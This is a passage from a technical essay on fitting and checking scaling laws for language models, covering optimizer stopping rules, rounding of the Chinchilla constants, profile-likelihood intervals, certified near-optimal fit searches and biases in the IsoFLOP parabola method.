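where f is the fitting loss before and after a step. For a large f, this is a test of relative improvement. When f is below 1, the denominator is 1, and the rule becomes a test of absolute improvement.

Suppose that a typical residual is 0.005, an error of half a percent. With the usual threshold of δ = 0.001, its Huber loss is 0.001 × (0.005 − 0.0005) = 4.5 × 10^−6, which is also roughly the average loss over all runs. A search that minimizes this average stops once a step reduces the loss by less than 0.05%, whereas a search that minimizes the sum over 400 runs, 0.0018, continues until a step reduces the loss by less than about 0.0001%.

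SciPy also stops the search when the slope of the loss is at most 10^−5 in every direction. The Huber loss limits this slope because, when the fit is far from the data, a change in a residual changes the loss by only δ times as much. The averaged loss therefore has a slope of at most about 0.0007 with respect to the logarithm of E, so the search starts with a slope no more than about 70 times the stopping threshold in that direction. Summing the loss over 400 runs instead of averaging it would make the slope 400 times larger without changing the threshold.

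Loose stopping rules cause the largest errors in a long, nearly flat valley, such as the one in which B and β rise together. A search moving along the valley improves the loss only slightly at each step, so it can meet the stopping rule while B is still at 411, when the best value is about 2,085. Bootstrap refits can stop at nearly the same place for the same reason. Their spread then mostly reflects how far the search moved before stopping, rather than sampling error.

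Minimizing an averaged Huber loss with SciPy's default settings is still common practice. Mlodozeniec and Frei did this when they reproduced the standard procedure on four ladders, one of them built from Chinchilla runs, and their results were between 2% and 180% above the lowest attainable fitting error. Every gap was below 10^−5 in absolute terms, which might look like convergence, but where the gap was 180%, the lowest attainable error must itself have been below 5.6 × 10^−6.

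Starting the fit from more points does not reliably solve the problem. On a ladder from Meta's Llama 3, Mlodozeniec and Frei got a better fit from 32 starting points than from a different grid of 3,125. Unlike an ordinary search, their certified fitting method gives a lower bound on the attainable error, so it can measure how far a fit is from the best possible one.

### Rounded exponents

Early stopping explains the narrow interval and the wrong constants, but not most of the poor fit reported in the first version of the replication. In that version, Besiroglu and colleagues compared their refit with the constants printed in the original paper. The printed formula missed the reconstructed losses by 0.05 on average, and the refit was closer for 90% of the runs. Besiroglu and colleagues later found more precise constants in the original paper's source file and concluded that rounding had caused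 most of the misfit.

The main source of error is β, which the paper rounds from 0.2849 to 0.28. The data term is B/D^β, so rounding multiplies it by D^0.0049. At 100 billion tokens, this factor is 1.13, which raises the data term from 0.302 to 0.342 nats. That increase of 0.040 is larger than the imprecision from reading losses off the plot's colours, which is at most about 0.015. The rounding matters this much because D is so large, and a small error ε in β changes the data term by a fraction of about ε × ln D. At a trillion tokens, ln D is 27.6, so rounding β to two decimals can shift the data term by up to about 14%, three decimals by 1.4% and four decimals by 0.14%.

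The refit has the same weakness, because the main equation in its first version gives the exponents as 0.35 and 0.37. Combined with the refit's A and B, these rounded values give 16 tokens per parameter for Gopher's compute, while the four-decimal values give 18. Papers need to print the constants of a scaling law to more digits than the standard errors would justify, because errors in the constants are strongly correlated. A standard error of 0.02 on β allows for B changing too, whereas rounding changes β alone.

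### Tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget

The practical result of the fit is a recommended model size. Minimizing the formula for a fixed C = 6ND gives

N_opt = G · (C/6)^a, with G = (αA / (βB))^(1/(α + β))

and the number of tokens is C/(6N_opt). Gopher's compute was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. For the refit, αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9. Their ratio is 0.2198, and raising it to the power 1/0.7136 gives G = 0.120. Multiplying by (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 gives about 72 billion parameters, which leaves 1.33 trillion tokens.

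| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 |
| Original, unrounded | 40 billion | 2.38 trillion | 59 |
| Original, as printed | 32 billion | 2.98 trillion | 93 |
| Chinchilla as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The unrounded constants reproduce the 40 billion parameters in Hoffmann and colleagues' plot, so the original team must have calculated with them. Besiroglu and colleagues give rounder figures, about 20 tokens per parameter for their fit and 70 for the original. Part of the difference comes from the compute level, because the ratio changes with compute unless a is exactly 0.5. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio falls by about 6% with the refit and rises by about 22% with the original unrounded constants, so the two recommendations move further apart as compute grows.

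At Gopher's compute budget, even a large error in model size raises the loss only slightly, because the loss is flat near its minimum. According to the refit, a model with 40 billion parameters would end with a loss only 0.003 nats higher than one with 72 billion. A developer who chose the better size could reach the smaller model's loss with 11% less compute. With the printed constants, 20% of the compute would be wasted. The 40-billion-parameter model also needs a trillion more tokens.

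The refit is much less precise for larger budgets. For 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Someone planning such a run from an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a would have missed nearly all of this uncertainty.

### Papers that used the constants

The training-curve and IsoFLOP methods give only the best split of a compute budget between model size and data, while the parametric formula predicts the loss for any combination of the two. This made the formula's constants attractive for other work. For example, a developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run, and needs the formula to estimate how much this raises the loss.

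Besiroglu and colleagues list several works that relied on the original constants. Sardana and colleagues used them to account for the cost of running a model when choosing its size, and Faiz and colleagues used them to weigh the carbon footprint of training against loss. A popular blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications", used them to argue that developers might be running out of training data. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the replication, had also used them in several studies, including one that estimated an upper bound on the compute needed to train models that could replace human researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues expected many of these results to need revision.

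For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the data term accounts for 66% of the loss above the floor under the printed constants and 48% under the refit, with the parameter term making up the rest. The printed constants therefore make a shortage of data look more serious than the refit does, at least for models of this size. They also put the loss floor 0.13 nats lower, which makes distant forecasts too optimistic about how far scaling can reduce the loss.

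### Limits of the replication

The refit has weaknesses too. It uses 240 reconstructed runs, while the original team had over 400 with exact losses. The plot's colour scale has only 256 steps between losses of 2 and 5, so each step is a change in loss of about 0.36%. The bootstrap refits also did not use the grid of starting points, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that a different algorithm, BFGS, got very close to the minimum without it. That probably holds for most resamples, but if some have a better fit at another local minimum, the standard errors are too small.

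The model sizes were also wrong. Derek Jones (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, extracted the points directly from the PDF. His compute values matched those of Besiroglu and colleagues, but his model sizes differed by about 10% because they had misjudged the position of the axis labels. When Jones repeated the bootstrap with corrected sizes, A fell from 482 to 370, α from 0.35 to 0.33 and E from 1.82 to 1.80, while B rose from 2,085 to 2,399. Each change is at most about one standard error. Jones gives the exponents to two decimals, which is too coarse for calculating tokens per parameter.

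Even the original table of model sizes is ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 models from their layer counts and widths. A standard formula gave a different size from the reported one for every model, by 7.4% on average and at most 15.2%. They ran the replication's fitting code on three versions of the sizes, and each gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They also showed why such errors have little effect on the exponents. If every size is too high by the same factor c, the fitted A is multiplied by c^α and α does not change. A uniform error of 10% changes A by only about 3%.

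The five excluded runs are a more serious problem. They had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Besiroglu and colleagues report that including them leaves the main conclusions unchanged, with the exponent a still at 0.512 and an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter. But the constants they print for this fit, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, instead give a = 0.567 and about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget.

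Leaving out five of the 245 runs thus moves β by about four of the refit's standard errors. There is a good case for leaving them out, since they are far from any sensible split and the formula may not hold there. But the bootstrap greatly understates how much this choice affects the recommendation, because every resample is drawn from the remaining 240 runs. The refit's agreement with the training-curve and IsoFLOP methods is better evidence for a ratio near 20 than the refit alone.

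### Checks that would have caught the fault

Some checks need only the published numbers, and the Chinchilla paper fails several of them. An estimate should lie inside its interval. If two exponents add up to 1, subtracting the endpoints of one interval from 1 should give the endpoints of the other. An interval much narrower than those from other methods on similar data needs an explanation. A reader can also put the printed constants into the formula and compare the predictions with the plotted losses. If nearly all the residuals have the same sign, either the constants were rounded too much or the fit is poor.

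Anyone with the data and code can test convergence directly:

- Multiply the fitting loss by 1,000, or sum it instead of averaging, and run the search again with tighter tolerances. The best constants do not depend on the scale of the loss, so if the forecast moves, the search had stopped early.
- Run the search from different starting points and with a second algorithm, and compare both the fitting losses and the forecasts. Similar losses with different forecasts suggest a flat valley.
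- Generate noiseless losses from known constants at the ladder's own sizes, and fit them. The code should recover the constants almost exactly.
- For each bootstrap resample, calculate the fitting loss of the full-data constants as well as that of the refit. The refit should never be worse, because the full-data constants were available to it.

The last of these can miss a fault if the refits start from the full-data constants, since a search that stops immediately is then no worse than its starting point. Starting each refit elsewhere avoids this. Bryant and Liu do so for their own scaling law, refitting each of 200 bootstrap resamples from scratch. They run 30 random starts for each main fit, and 200 for a competing formula with more local minima.

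A single successful fit is weak evidence that the code is reliable. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* tested five fitting methods on simulated data, with 9,216 noisy fits for each method. The worst error in an exponent was 44% for the version closest to Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric method. The paper argues that occasional large failures are perhaps the greatest practical risk, because a developer usually runs a scaling study only once. That developer has to check for a failure deliberately, without the thousands of good fits that make one stand out in a simulation.

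## Finding all the curves that fit nearly as well

A converged search returns the constants with the lowest fitting error, but other constants may fit almost as well and give a very different forecast. Profile likelihood finds such constants by examining one quantity at a time. The analyst holds that quantity at a chosen value, refits everything else, and records how much worse the fit becomes. A newer method searches the whole space of constants and returns the range of forecasts from every curve whose fit is within a set tolerance of the best fit.

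### Two curves that agree on the ladder

Let x be compute divided by that of the smallest run, and suppose a ladder extends from x = 1 to x = 1,000. Consider two curves:

L₁ = 2.0 + 2.0x^−0.15

L₂ = 1.7 + 2.3x^−0.119

| x | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| 10 | 3.416 | 3.449 |
| 100 | 3.002 | 3.030 |
| 1,000 | 2.710 | 2.711 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.252 | 2.144 |

Within the ladder the curves differ by at most about 1%, which is no more than the usual scatter between runs, but beyond it they separate. The first curve reaches a loss of 2.25 at x = 1.05 million and the second at 167,000, about a sixth of that. The first reaches 2.1 at 470 million and the second at 2.4 million, a ratio of about 200. Only the second curve reaches 2.0, at 27 million.

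The two curves agree on the ladder because a change in the loss floor can be offset by a change in the exponent. A lower floor leaves more loss above it, so the same observed improvement is a smaller share of that excess and needs a smaller exponent. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss are especially sensitive because the curves are nearly flat that far out. On the first curve near x = 1 million, cutting the loss by 1% takes about 1.8 times the compute.

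Fits to Chinchilla data show the same trade-off. Along the compute-optimal path, the exponent on compute is αβ/(α + β). The original unrounded constants give 0.155 with a floor of 1.69, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.178 with a floor of 1.82. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixed the exponent at 1/6 on theoretical grounds, fitted seven compute-optimal points, and got a floor of 1.76 with an R² of 0.9995. That R² is weak support for 1/6, since a nearby exponent with a refitted floor would fit about as well.

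Some conclusions hold despite the trade-off. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) refitted its scaling laws for image-text models at a series of fixed floors. Lowering the floor lowered every exponent, but the order of the exponents on the multimodal task stayed the same. The compute at which one architecture would overtake another was much more sensitive to the choice of floor. Fitting the wrong curve shape can also produce a false floor. When *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) fitted a standard formula to curves whose true floor was zero, the fitted floor's share ranged from 0.01 to 0.98 depending on the shape of the curve.

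An undetermined floor does less harm when the target loss is well above it. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collider experiments. Floors from 0 to about 0.2 fitted almost equally well. They then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest fitted run, and every loss came within 0.7% of its forecast. Those losses were all near 0.77, well above even a floor of 0.2. Small percentage errors were also easier to achieve because the loss hardly changed. The largest model's loss differed from its forecast by only 0.22%, but that error is almost a third of the improvement from the last tripling of compute.

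### Holding one quantity fixed

To profile the loss floor, an analyst would:

1. Fit all the constants and record the highest log-likelihood.
2. Hold the floor at a value slightly away from its best estimate.
3. Refit all the other constants and record the new log-likelihood.
4. Move the floor further out and refit again, in both directions.
5. Keep every floor whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

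The floors that were kept form an approximate 95% confidence interval. The 1.92 comes from the normal distribution, whose log-density is z²/2 below its peak at z standard deviations from the centre. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the centre, and 1.96²/2 is 1.92. Equivalently, twice the drop in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 3.84, or twice 1.92.

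For normal errors, the drop depends only on the sum of squared residuals, S. If the scatter σ of single runs is known, the drop is (S − S_min)/(2σ²). If σ must be estimated from the same n residuals, the drop is (n/2) · ln(S/S_min).

Suppose seven runs, spaced evenly in log x from 1 to 1,000, fall exactly on the first curve, and the known scatter is 0.5%. The table shows the results when the analyst fixes the floor at different values and refits the other two constants.

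| Floor held at | Refitted exponent | Drop in log-likelihood | Forecast loss at x = 1 million | x needed for a loss of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.120 | 2.02 | 2.13 | 137,000 |
| 1.9 | 0.139 | 0.30 | 2.21 | 400,000 |
| 2.0 | 0.150 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.05 million |
| 2.1 | 0.163 | 0.41 | 2.30 | 5.8 million |
| 2.2 | 0.179 | 1.95 | 2.35 | 510 million |

The first and last rows are just outside the limit, so the interval for the floor runs from 1.71 to just under 2.20. Between those two rows the forecast loss changes by 10%, and the compute needed for a loss of 2.25 changes by a factor of about 3,700.

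The derivative formula from the section on resampling gives 1.76 to 2.24 for the same floor. This interval is symmetric because the formula uses only the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. The profile interval follows the log-likelihood itself, which falls more steeply on the high side. The difference matters most when the data cannot limit a constant in one direction. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) points out that curvature-based intervals do not detect this problem. They are finite even where the log-likelihood levels off and never drops far enough to end the interval.

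### Profiling the forecast itself

A developer usually wants an interval for a forecast, not for the floor. One way to get it is to rewrite the formula so that the forecast is one of its constants. If z is the loss at the target x₀, the three-constant law becomes

L(x) = E + (z − E) · (x/x₀)^−α

The analyst then fixes z at each of a series of values and refits E and α each time. In the seven-run example with x₀ = 1 million, the 95% interval for z runs from about 2.14 to 2.35. The same substitution works for the Chinchilla formula, with z replacing A.

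Kreutz, Raue and Timmer (2011), in *Likelihood based observability analysis and confidence intervals for predictions of dynamic models*, developed this approach for models of biochemical reactions, where such a rewriting is rarely possible. They instead add an invented observation at the target, with a chosen value and error, and refit as usual. Removing the invented observation's contribution from the log-likelihood gives one point on the profile, at the value the refitted curve forecasts. Because the method scans only the forecast, it needs a few dozen refits, compared with thousands for a bootstrap, and it works even when the data don't determine some of the constants.

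We can get a prediction interval for a new run by leaving in the invented observation's contribution and setting that observation's error equal to the scatter of a single real run. In the seven-run example, this interval would be only about 2% wider than the interval for the curve, because the uncertainty about the curve is about five times that scatter.

Some profiles give intervals that are unbounded on one side. Kreutz and colleagues simulated a substance A that turns into B and then into C, with measurements only of C. The intervals for A and B were finite when the measurements continued until C had nearly levelled off, but had no upper end when the measurements stopped during the early rise. A scaling ladder that stops well above its floor has the same weakness. If the scatter in the seven-run example were 1% instead of 0.5%, every drop in the table would be a quarter as large. A floor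 of 2.25 would then be well within the interval, and with that floor no amount of compute reaches a loss of 2.25. The interval for the compute required to reach that loss would therefore correctly have a lower end but no upper one.

Each profile interval is valid for only one target, so a band drawn through the intervals for many targets does not have a 95% chance of containing the whole curve.

### Turning the Huber loss into a likelihood

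Most scaling fits minimize a Huber loss H, so profiling them requires the matching error distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−H). *An Alternative Probabilistic Interpretation of the Huber Loss* (2019) notes that this distribution has the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution, where the log-density falls in proportion to the distance from the centre.

That density does not work as it stands because its width is fixed. With the usual threshold of δ = 0.001, the typical error under exp(−H) is about 1,000 in log loss, whereas real residuals are near 0.005. Every reasonable curve would have almost the same likelihood, so all of them would pass the 1.92 rule. Besiroglu and colleagues solved this by dividing the residuals by a scale σ, which they fitted along with the other constants.

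The fitted scale is so small that the normal centre practically disappears, leaving a Laplace distribution. The drop in log-likelihood is then close to n · ln(S/S_min), where S is now the sum of the absolute residuals. The log-likelihood of their refit corresponds to an average absolute residual of about 0.5%.

With a Laplace likelihood, the 1.92 rule works in large samples if the errors follow a Laplace distribution. If the errors are normal, twice the drop in log-likelihood is on average 1.57 times what it should be, because the Laplace likelihood implies the wrong amount of information in the residuals. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true value about 88% of the time. The analyst can check which distribution the residuals resemble, or set the limit by simulation.

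### When the 1.92 rule fails

The rule is an approximation for large samples, and scaling fits often violate all three of the main conditions that *Likelihood-ratio test statistic for the finite-sample case* (Tönsing, Steiert and colleagues, 2023) lists for it: enough data, constants that the data can determine, and true values away from the edge of the allowed range.

With few runs, the residuals understate σ, as they do in a residual bootstrap. For squared errors, a better limit comes from the F distribution:

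S ≤ S_min · (1 + F/(n − p))

Here p is the number of fitted constants, and F is the 95th percentile with 1 and n − p degrees of freedom. For seven runs and three constants, the F limit allows S to rise to 2.93 times its minimum. The 1.92 rule allows S to rise to only 1.73 times its minimum, which gives coverage of about 84%. The F limit is exact for straight-line fits and approximate for curves with a floor.

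The log-likelihood may have no peak at the edge of the allowed range. If the true floor is zero and the fit cannot go below zero, the best floor is exactly zero in about half of all data sets, so the drop in log-likelihood at the true value is also zero. The correct limit then falls to 1.35, and the 1.92 rule gives a wider interval than necessary. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) explains that with two constants at their edges, twice the drop follows a mixture of chi-squared distributions with zero, one and two degrees of freedom, in proportions of 1:2:1.

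A fitted floor stuck at the limit of its allowed range can do more damage to the intervals of the other constants. In the jet study, the fitted floor fell to its lower limit of 10^−12, and refits to subsamples then gave a narrow range for the data exponent, 0.057 to 0.063. When Uslu and colleagues allowed a higher floor, the exponent could rise to about 0.09. They sensibly reported an upper limit of about 0.2 for the floor, since the task must have a floor above zero.

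Dependent errors make the log-likelihood fall too fast, because the calculation counts shared errors as separate evidence. *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models* finds that wrong assumptions about noise can dramatically affect inference even when the model is right. With the ten correlated readings per run from the earlier example, the limit for a comparison between runs would have to rise 8.2-fold, from 1.92 to about 15.7.

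The analyst can replace the standard limit with one found by simulation. To do this, the analyst generates many data sets from the fitted curve with realistic noise, including any shared errors, and fits the curve to each one twice, once freely and once with the quantity held at its known true value. The 95th percentile of the resulting drops is the new limit. It is hard to guess in advance whether the standard limit will make intervals too wide or too narrow. In the small reaction model of Kreutz and colleagues, it made them slightly too wide, and simulated limits brought coverage close to the stated level. Tönsing and colleagues tested 19 published biological models with realistic amounts of data and concluded that corrections were necessary to avoid intervals that were too narrow.

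### Use in scaling papers

Profile likelihood seems to be rare in work on scaling laws. Most papers that report intervals use a bootstrap, and a few, such as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), use the derivative formula. Some researchers also examine how their fitted constants vary together. McCourt and colleagues plotted pairs of constants from their bootstrap refits and found only weak correlations among the main ones. But they had fixed the loss floor, which removes its trade-off with the exponents.

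*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) studies how much models trained from different random seeds disagree. It profiled a single floor shared by five model families. The fit used 28 settings and 11 constants, leaving 17 degrees of freedom, for which the F limit allowed a fitting error up to 1.26 times the minimum. The best floor was 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a range from 0.260 to 0.352.

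The paper then lowered the upper end of the floor's range to 0.334, because an existing model had achieved that loss on the same text. Any developer can apply this check, since the floor cannot be higher than a loss some model has reached on the same data. For a trillion-parameter model in the Qwen family, the paper forecast that 33% of the avoidable loss would show up as disagreement, but the forecast still ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the floor.

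The paper calls this a sensitivity range, not a confidence interval, because its weights did not reflect the actual error variances and the refits did not vary the laws for disagreement, which were fitted separately.

Profiles may be most useful for showing which quantities a ladder determines. According to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the width of the interval for the amplitude A is inversely proportional to the gap between the formula's exponents, while the interval for a suitable combination of constants stays bounded. The forecast's interval may therefore be narrow even when the interval for A is wide, and only a profile of the forecast can show whether it is.

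### Searching every curve within a tolerance

A profile still depends on each refit finding its best constants. The certified search of Mlodozeniec and Frei avoids this dependence. It can also find the range of forecasts across the near-optimal set, which contains every combination of constants whose fitting error is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum.

Their method starts with a change of variables. For a law in compute alone, let s = ln(x/x_min), where x_min is the smallest run. Let C be the penalty above the floor at that run, and let r = e^−α. The law becomes

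L = E + C · r^s

Since s is never negative on the ladder, raising E, C or r never lowers the predicted loss of a run. A box of constants is a range for each of E, C and r. The corner where all three are lowest so gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the corner where all three are highest gives the highest.

These two corners limit how well any curve in the box can fit. If the box's predictions for a run extend from 2.60 to 2.65 and the measured loss is 2.71, every curve in the box misses that run by at least 2.2%. Averaging the Huber losses of these unavoidable misses gives a lower bound on the fitting error for the whole box. The search then proceeds by branch and bound:

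1. Start with one box that contains all the constants under consideration.
2. Take the box with the lowest bound and split it in two along its widest side.
3. Test a curve from each half, and keep the best curve found so far.
4. Discard any box whose lower bound is worse than that curve's error.
5. Stop when the best curve's error is within the tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

No curve in the original box can then fit better than the best one found by more than the tolerance. To find the highest forecast, a second search examines the boxes with the highest possible forecasts first and discards those that cannot fit well enough. It stops when every curve in the box with the highest possible forecast fits within the tolerance plus a small margin. The same method finds the lowest forecast by starting with the boxes that have the lowest possible forecasts.

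The guarantee requires a lot of computation. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies the computation by eight for a formula with three constants and by 32 for one with five. Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the best fit for the five-constant Chinchilla formula, but they didn't have enough computing power to certify its forecast ranges at tight tolerances.

The demonstration of the certified range used ten simulated runs from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP with 2% noise. Two fits with three constants each had errors that differed by less than 0.12%, and the better one was within 0.02% of the minimum error. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. At that same compute, all the fits within 1% of the minimum error predicted losses between 0.120 and 0.239.

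They also examined four real ladders with 81 to 149 runs each: Chinchilla, Llama 3, Apple's DCLM runs and the open Delphi suite. On each, they ran the standard search from 3,125 starting points, then looked for other curves with an error no higher than that of the curve it found. At 300 times the largest run's compute, with 20 tokens per parameter, the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic of these curves. They found these curves by local search, so the full ranges are at least this wide.

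Part of this ambiguity comes from the poor optimization described earlier, which left the standard fits 2% to 180% above the minimum error. On a ladder of 81 runs or more, a curve with 180% excess error has a log-likelihood more than 40 units below the best fit's, and no reasonable confidence interval would include it. Better searches would shrink the ranges on such ladders, though Mlodozeniec and Frei could not say by how much. The factors of 14 to 146 measure how much a developer's forecast can depend on arbitrary search settings, rather than statistical uncertainty.

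### A tolerance is not a confidence level

The probability attached to a range of all fits within 1% of the minimum depends on the number of runs and the error distribution. The table shows how much a 1% rise above the minimum lowers the log-likelihood, and how large a rise would reach the 1.92 limit.

| Runs | Cost of a 1% rise, squared errors | Cost of a 1% rise, absolute errors | Rise at the limit, squared errors | Rise at the limit, absolute errors |
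|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 47% | 21% |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 10% | 5% |
| 123 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 240 | 1.19 | 2.39 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

With normal errors, a curve whose squared error is 1% above the minimum is inside the 95% region for both 40 and 240 runs, so a developer has no statistical reason to reject it. The Huber loss behaves more like absolute error, and a 1% rise in it is just outside the region at 240 runs. A 1% allowance is far too strict for a short ladder. With ten runs and three constants, the allowance in squared error should be about 80%, including the F correction. The certified range of 0.120 to 0.239 is therefore much narrower than a 95% interval for the same ten runs.

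A developer can choose the tolerance from the likelihood instead, then use the certified search to make sure no acceptable curve is missing. The range still includes only curves of the assumed shape. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated their ten runs from two power laws joined at a bend, with no floor, and fitted a single power law with a floor. Their formula gives a true loss of 0.045 at the target, less than half the lower end of the certified range. The fitting error is a warning sign, since it implies the best curve misses the runs by about 6% on average, three times the noise in the data.

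## Fitting choices that shift the forecast or its interval

The methods in the previous section find every curve of one shape that fits one set of data. Before using them, an analyst decides which runs to include, how to score errors in the fit and how to count a model's parameters. An interval usually shows how much the forecast would vary if the noise in the data changed but these decisions did not, so it can be narrow and still exclude the true value.

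### Why a parabola misses the best model size

The IsoFLOP method can give a wrong forecast even when the data contain no noise. At each compute budget, the analyst fits a parabola to loss against log model size and takes its lowest point as the best size. The analyst then fits a power law to these best sizes to make the forecast. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Eric Czech and colleagues show that the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place whenever the exponents α and β differ.

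Let w be ln(N/N_opt), the logarithm of a model's size relative to the best size. At fixed compute, the Chinchilla formula becomes

L = E + k(β·e^(−αw) + α·e^(βw))

where k is a constant. If α is larger than β, a model that is ten times too small loses more than one that is ten times too large. A parabola rises equally on both sides, so the best-fitting one has its vertex too far towards large models. For 15 sizes spaced evenly in log size between 1/m and m times the optimum, a third-order expansion gives

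error in ln N ≈ 0.114 · (α − β) · (ln m)²

With Chinchilla's printed exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, and a ±16× grid (m = 16), the error is 0.053, so the method recommends 5.1% too few tokens. Czech and colleagues found the same figure by simulation. They also describe this as a 4.1% error in the power law's intercept, but that is a percentage of the intercept's logarithm, so it would change with the units. A ±2× grid reduces the error in tokens to 0.3%. When α is three times β, the ±16× grid gives an error of 23%.

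The error is the same at every budget, so the estimated optima lie exactly on a line with the right exponent but the wrong intercept. Resampling those optima would give a zero-width interval that excludes the true value.

A narrower grid reduces this bias but makes the result more sensitive to where the grid is centred, and developers have to guess the optimum before they train the models. If they centre a very narrow grid on three times the optimal number of tokens, they overestimate that number by about 4%, even when both exponents equal 0.31. The fitted exponent is still correct if the offset is constant, but if the offset grows with compute, the exponent is wrong too and the error increases as the forecast extends further. With unequal exponents and a drifting centre, Czech and colleagues found errors of up to 35% in tokens at 1,000 times the largest budget.

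### The cost for Llama 3, and two remedies

Czech and colleagues read the IsoFLOP points off a plot in Meta's Llama 3 paper and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the compute budget of the 405-billion-parameter model. Fitting parabolas to these points gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than fitting the Chinchilla formula directly. If the direct fit is right, training on the higher token count would waste 6.5% of the compute budget, which they estimate is worth $1.4 million, with a 90% bootstrap interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million.

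The dollar figures may be too low. They imply a total cost of about $21 million, but the run would cost about $43 million on Nvidia H100 chips at their 16-bit speed, given the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation.

Unequal exponents explain little of the Llama 3 error, because β was about 0.97 times α. In a simulation with the same exponents and a grid that drifted to three times the optimum, the waste was only 0.2%. The real curves had many points on one side of the minimum, and some were so flat that they barely constrained the vertex. Czech and colleagues removed points outside a symmetric window around each minimum, then removed whole budgets where the curvature was not significantly above zero. After this, the parabolas and the direct fit gave nearly the same recommendation. Similar filtering of the Chinchilla runs reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

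These percentages measure disagreement between two fits, since nobody has trained both recommended models. The agreement after filtering is good evidence for the direct fit on Llama 3, but weaker evidence for the one on Chinchilla, where a sizeable gap remains.

The other remedy is to fit the whole formula by variable projection. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds the best values of those three constants in one step, and the search covers only the two exponents. This search is much less likely to stop early because the curvature of the fitting error is more even across directions. In one simulated example, the curvature in the steepest direction was 3.5 × 10^11 times that in the flattest when the search covered all five constants, and 11 times when it covered only the exponents.

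On noisy simulated data with off-centre grids, the worst error in the exponent a was 716% for the parabola method and 34% for variable projection. Even with equal exponents and perfectly centred grids, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance of the variable projection estimates, which makes their intervals 2.8 times as wide. Variable projection relies on squared errors, so it does not directly allow a Huber loss, and an outlier can have a large effect on the fit. It still assumes the Chinchilla formula has the right shape.

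### The gap between the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

Training choices can shift a forecast much further. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.88, or C^0.73 after a correction for batch size. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent near 0.50. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the gap using more than 900 training runs, starting with a set-up close to Kaplan's and correcting it step by step. The table gives the results on one data set, RefinedWeb, with 95% intervals and the model size each fit recommends for Chinchilla's compute.

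| Set-up | Exponent a | Recommended parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 3 trillion (3–4 trillion) |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 787 billion (630–916 billion) |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 292 billion (249–355 billion) |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 183 billion (152–240 billion) |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 77 billion (70–86 billion) |

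They identified three main causes, and each distorts the small runs most:

- Kaplan's count left out the model's last layer, which understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.
- During warmup, the learning rate (the size of each update) rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, so small models needed more tokens than would otherwise have been best just to get past it.
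- A fixed batch of about half a million tokens gave small models only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size corrected this.

Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected learning-rate decay, but adding it moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571.

None of the intervals for model size overlap, and the only exponent intervals that touch are for the shorter warmup and the matched decay, which meet at 0.59. Each bootstrap allowed for noise in the losses but kept the training recipe fixed. R² did not reveal the effect of the recipe either, since it was 0.999 for the set-up close to Kaplan's and 0.997 for the tuned one. On a second data set, OpenWebText2, the exponents were similar, but the intervals for the last two set-ups were wider and met at 0.54.

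Each interval is doubtful for a distant forecast, even one that assumes the same recipe. Porian and colleagues point out that all three faults matter less as models grow: the last layer becomes a negligible share of compute, a fixed warmup becomes short relative to training, and tuning matters less. The largest budget in these fits was 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 23,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. A developer who kept the untuned recipe would probably find that the small-scale trend did not continue.

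### The size of each choice's effect

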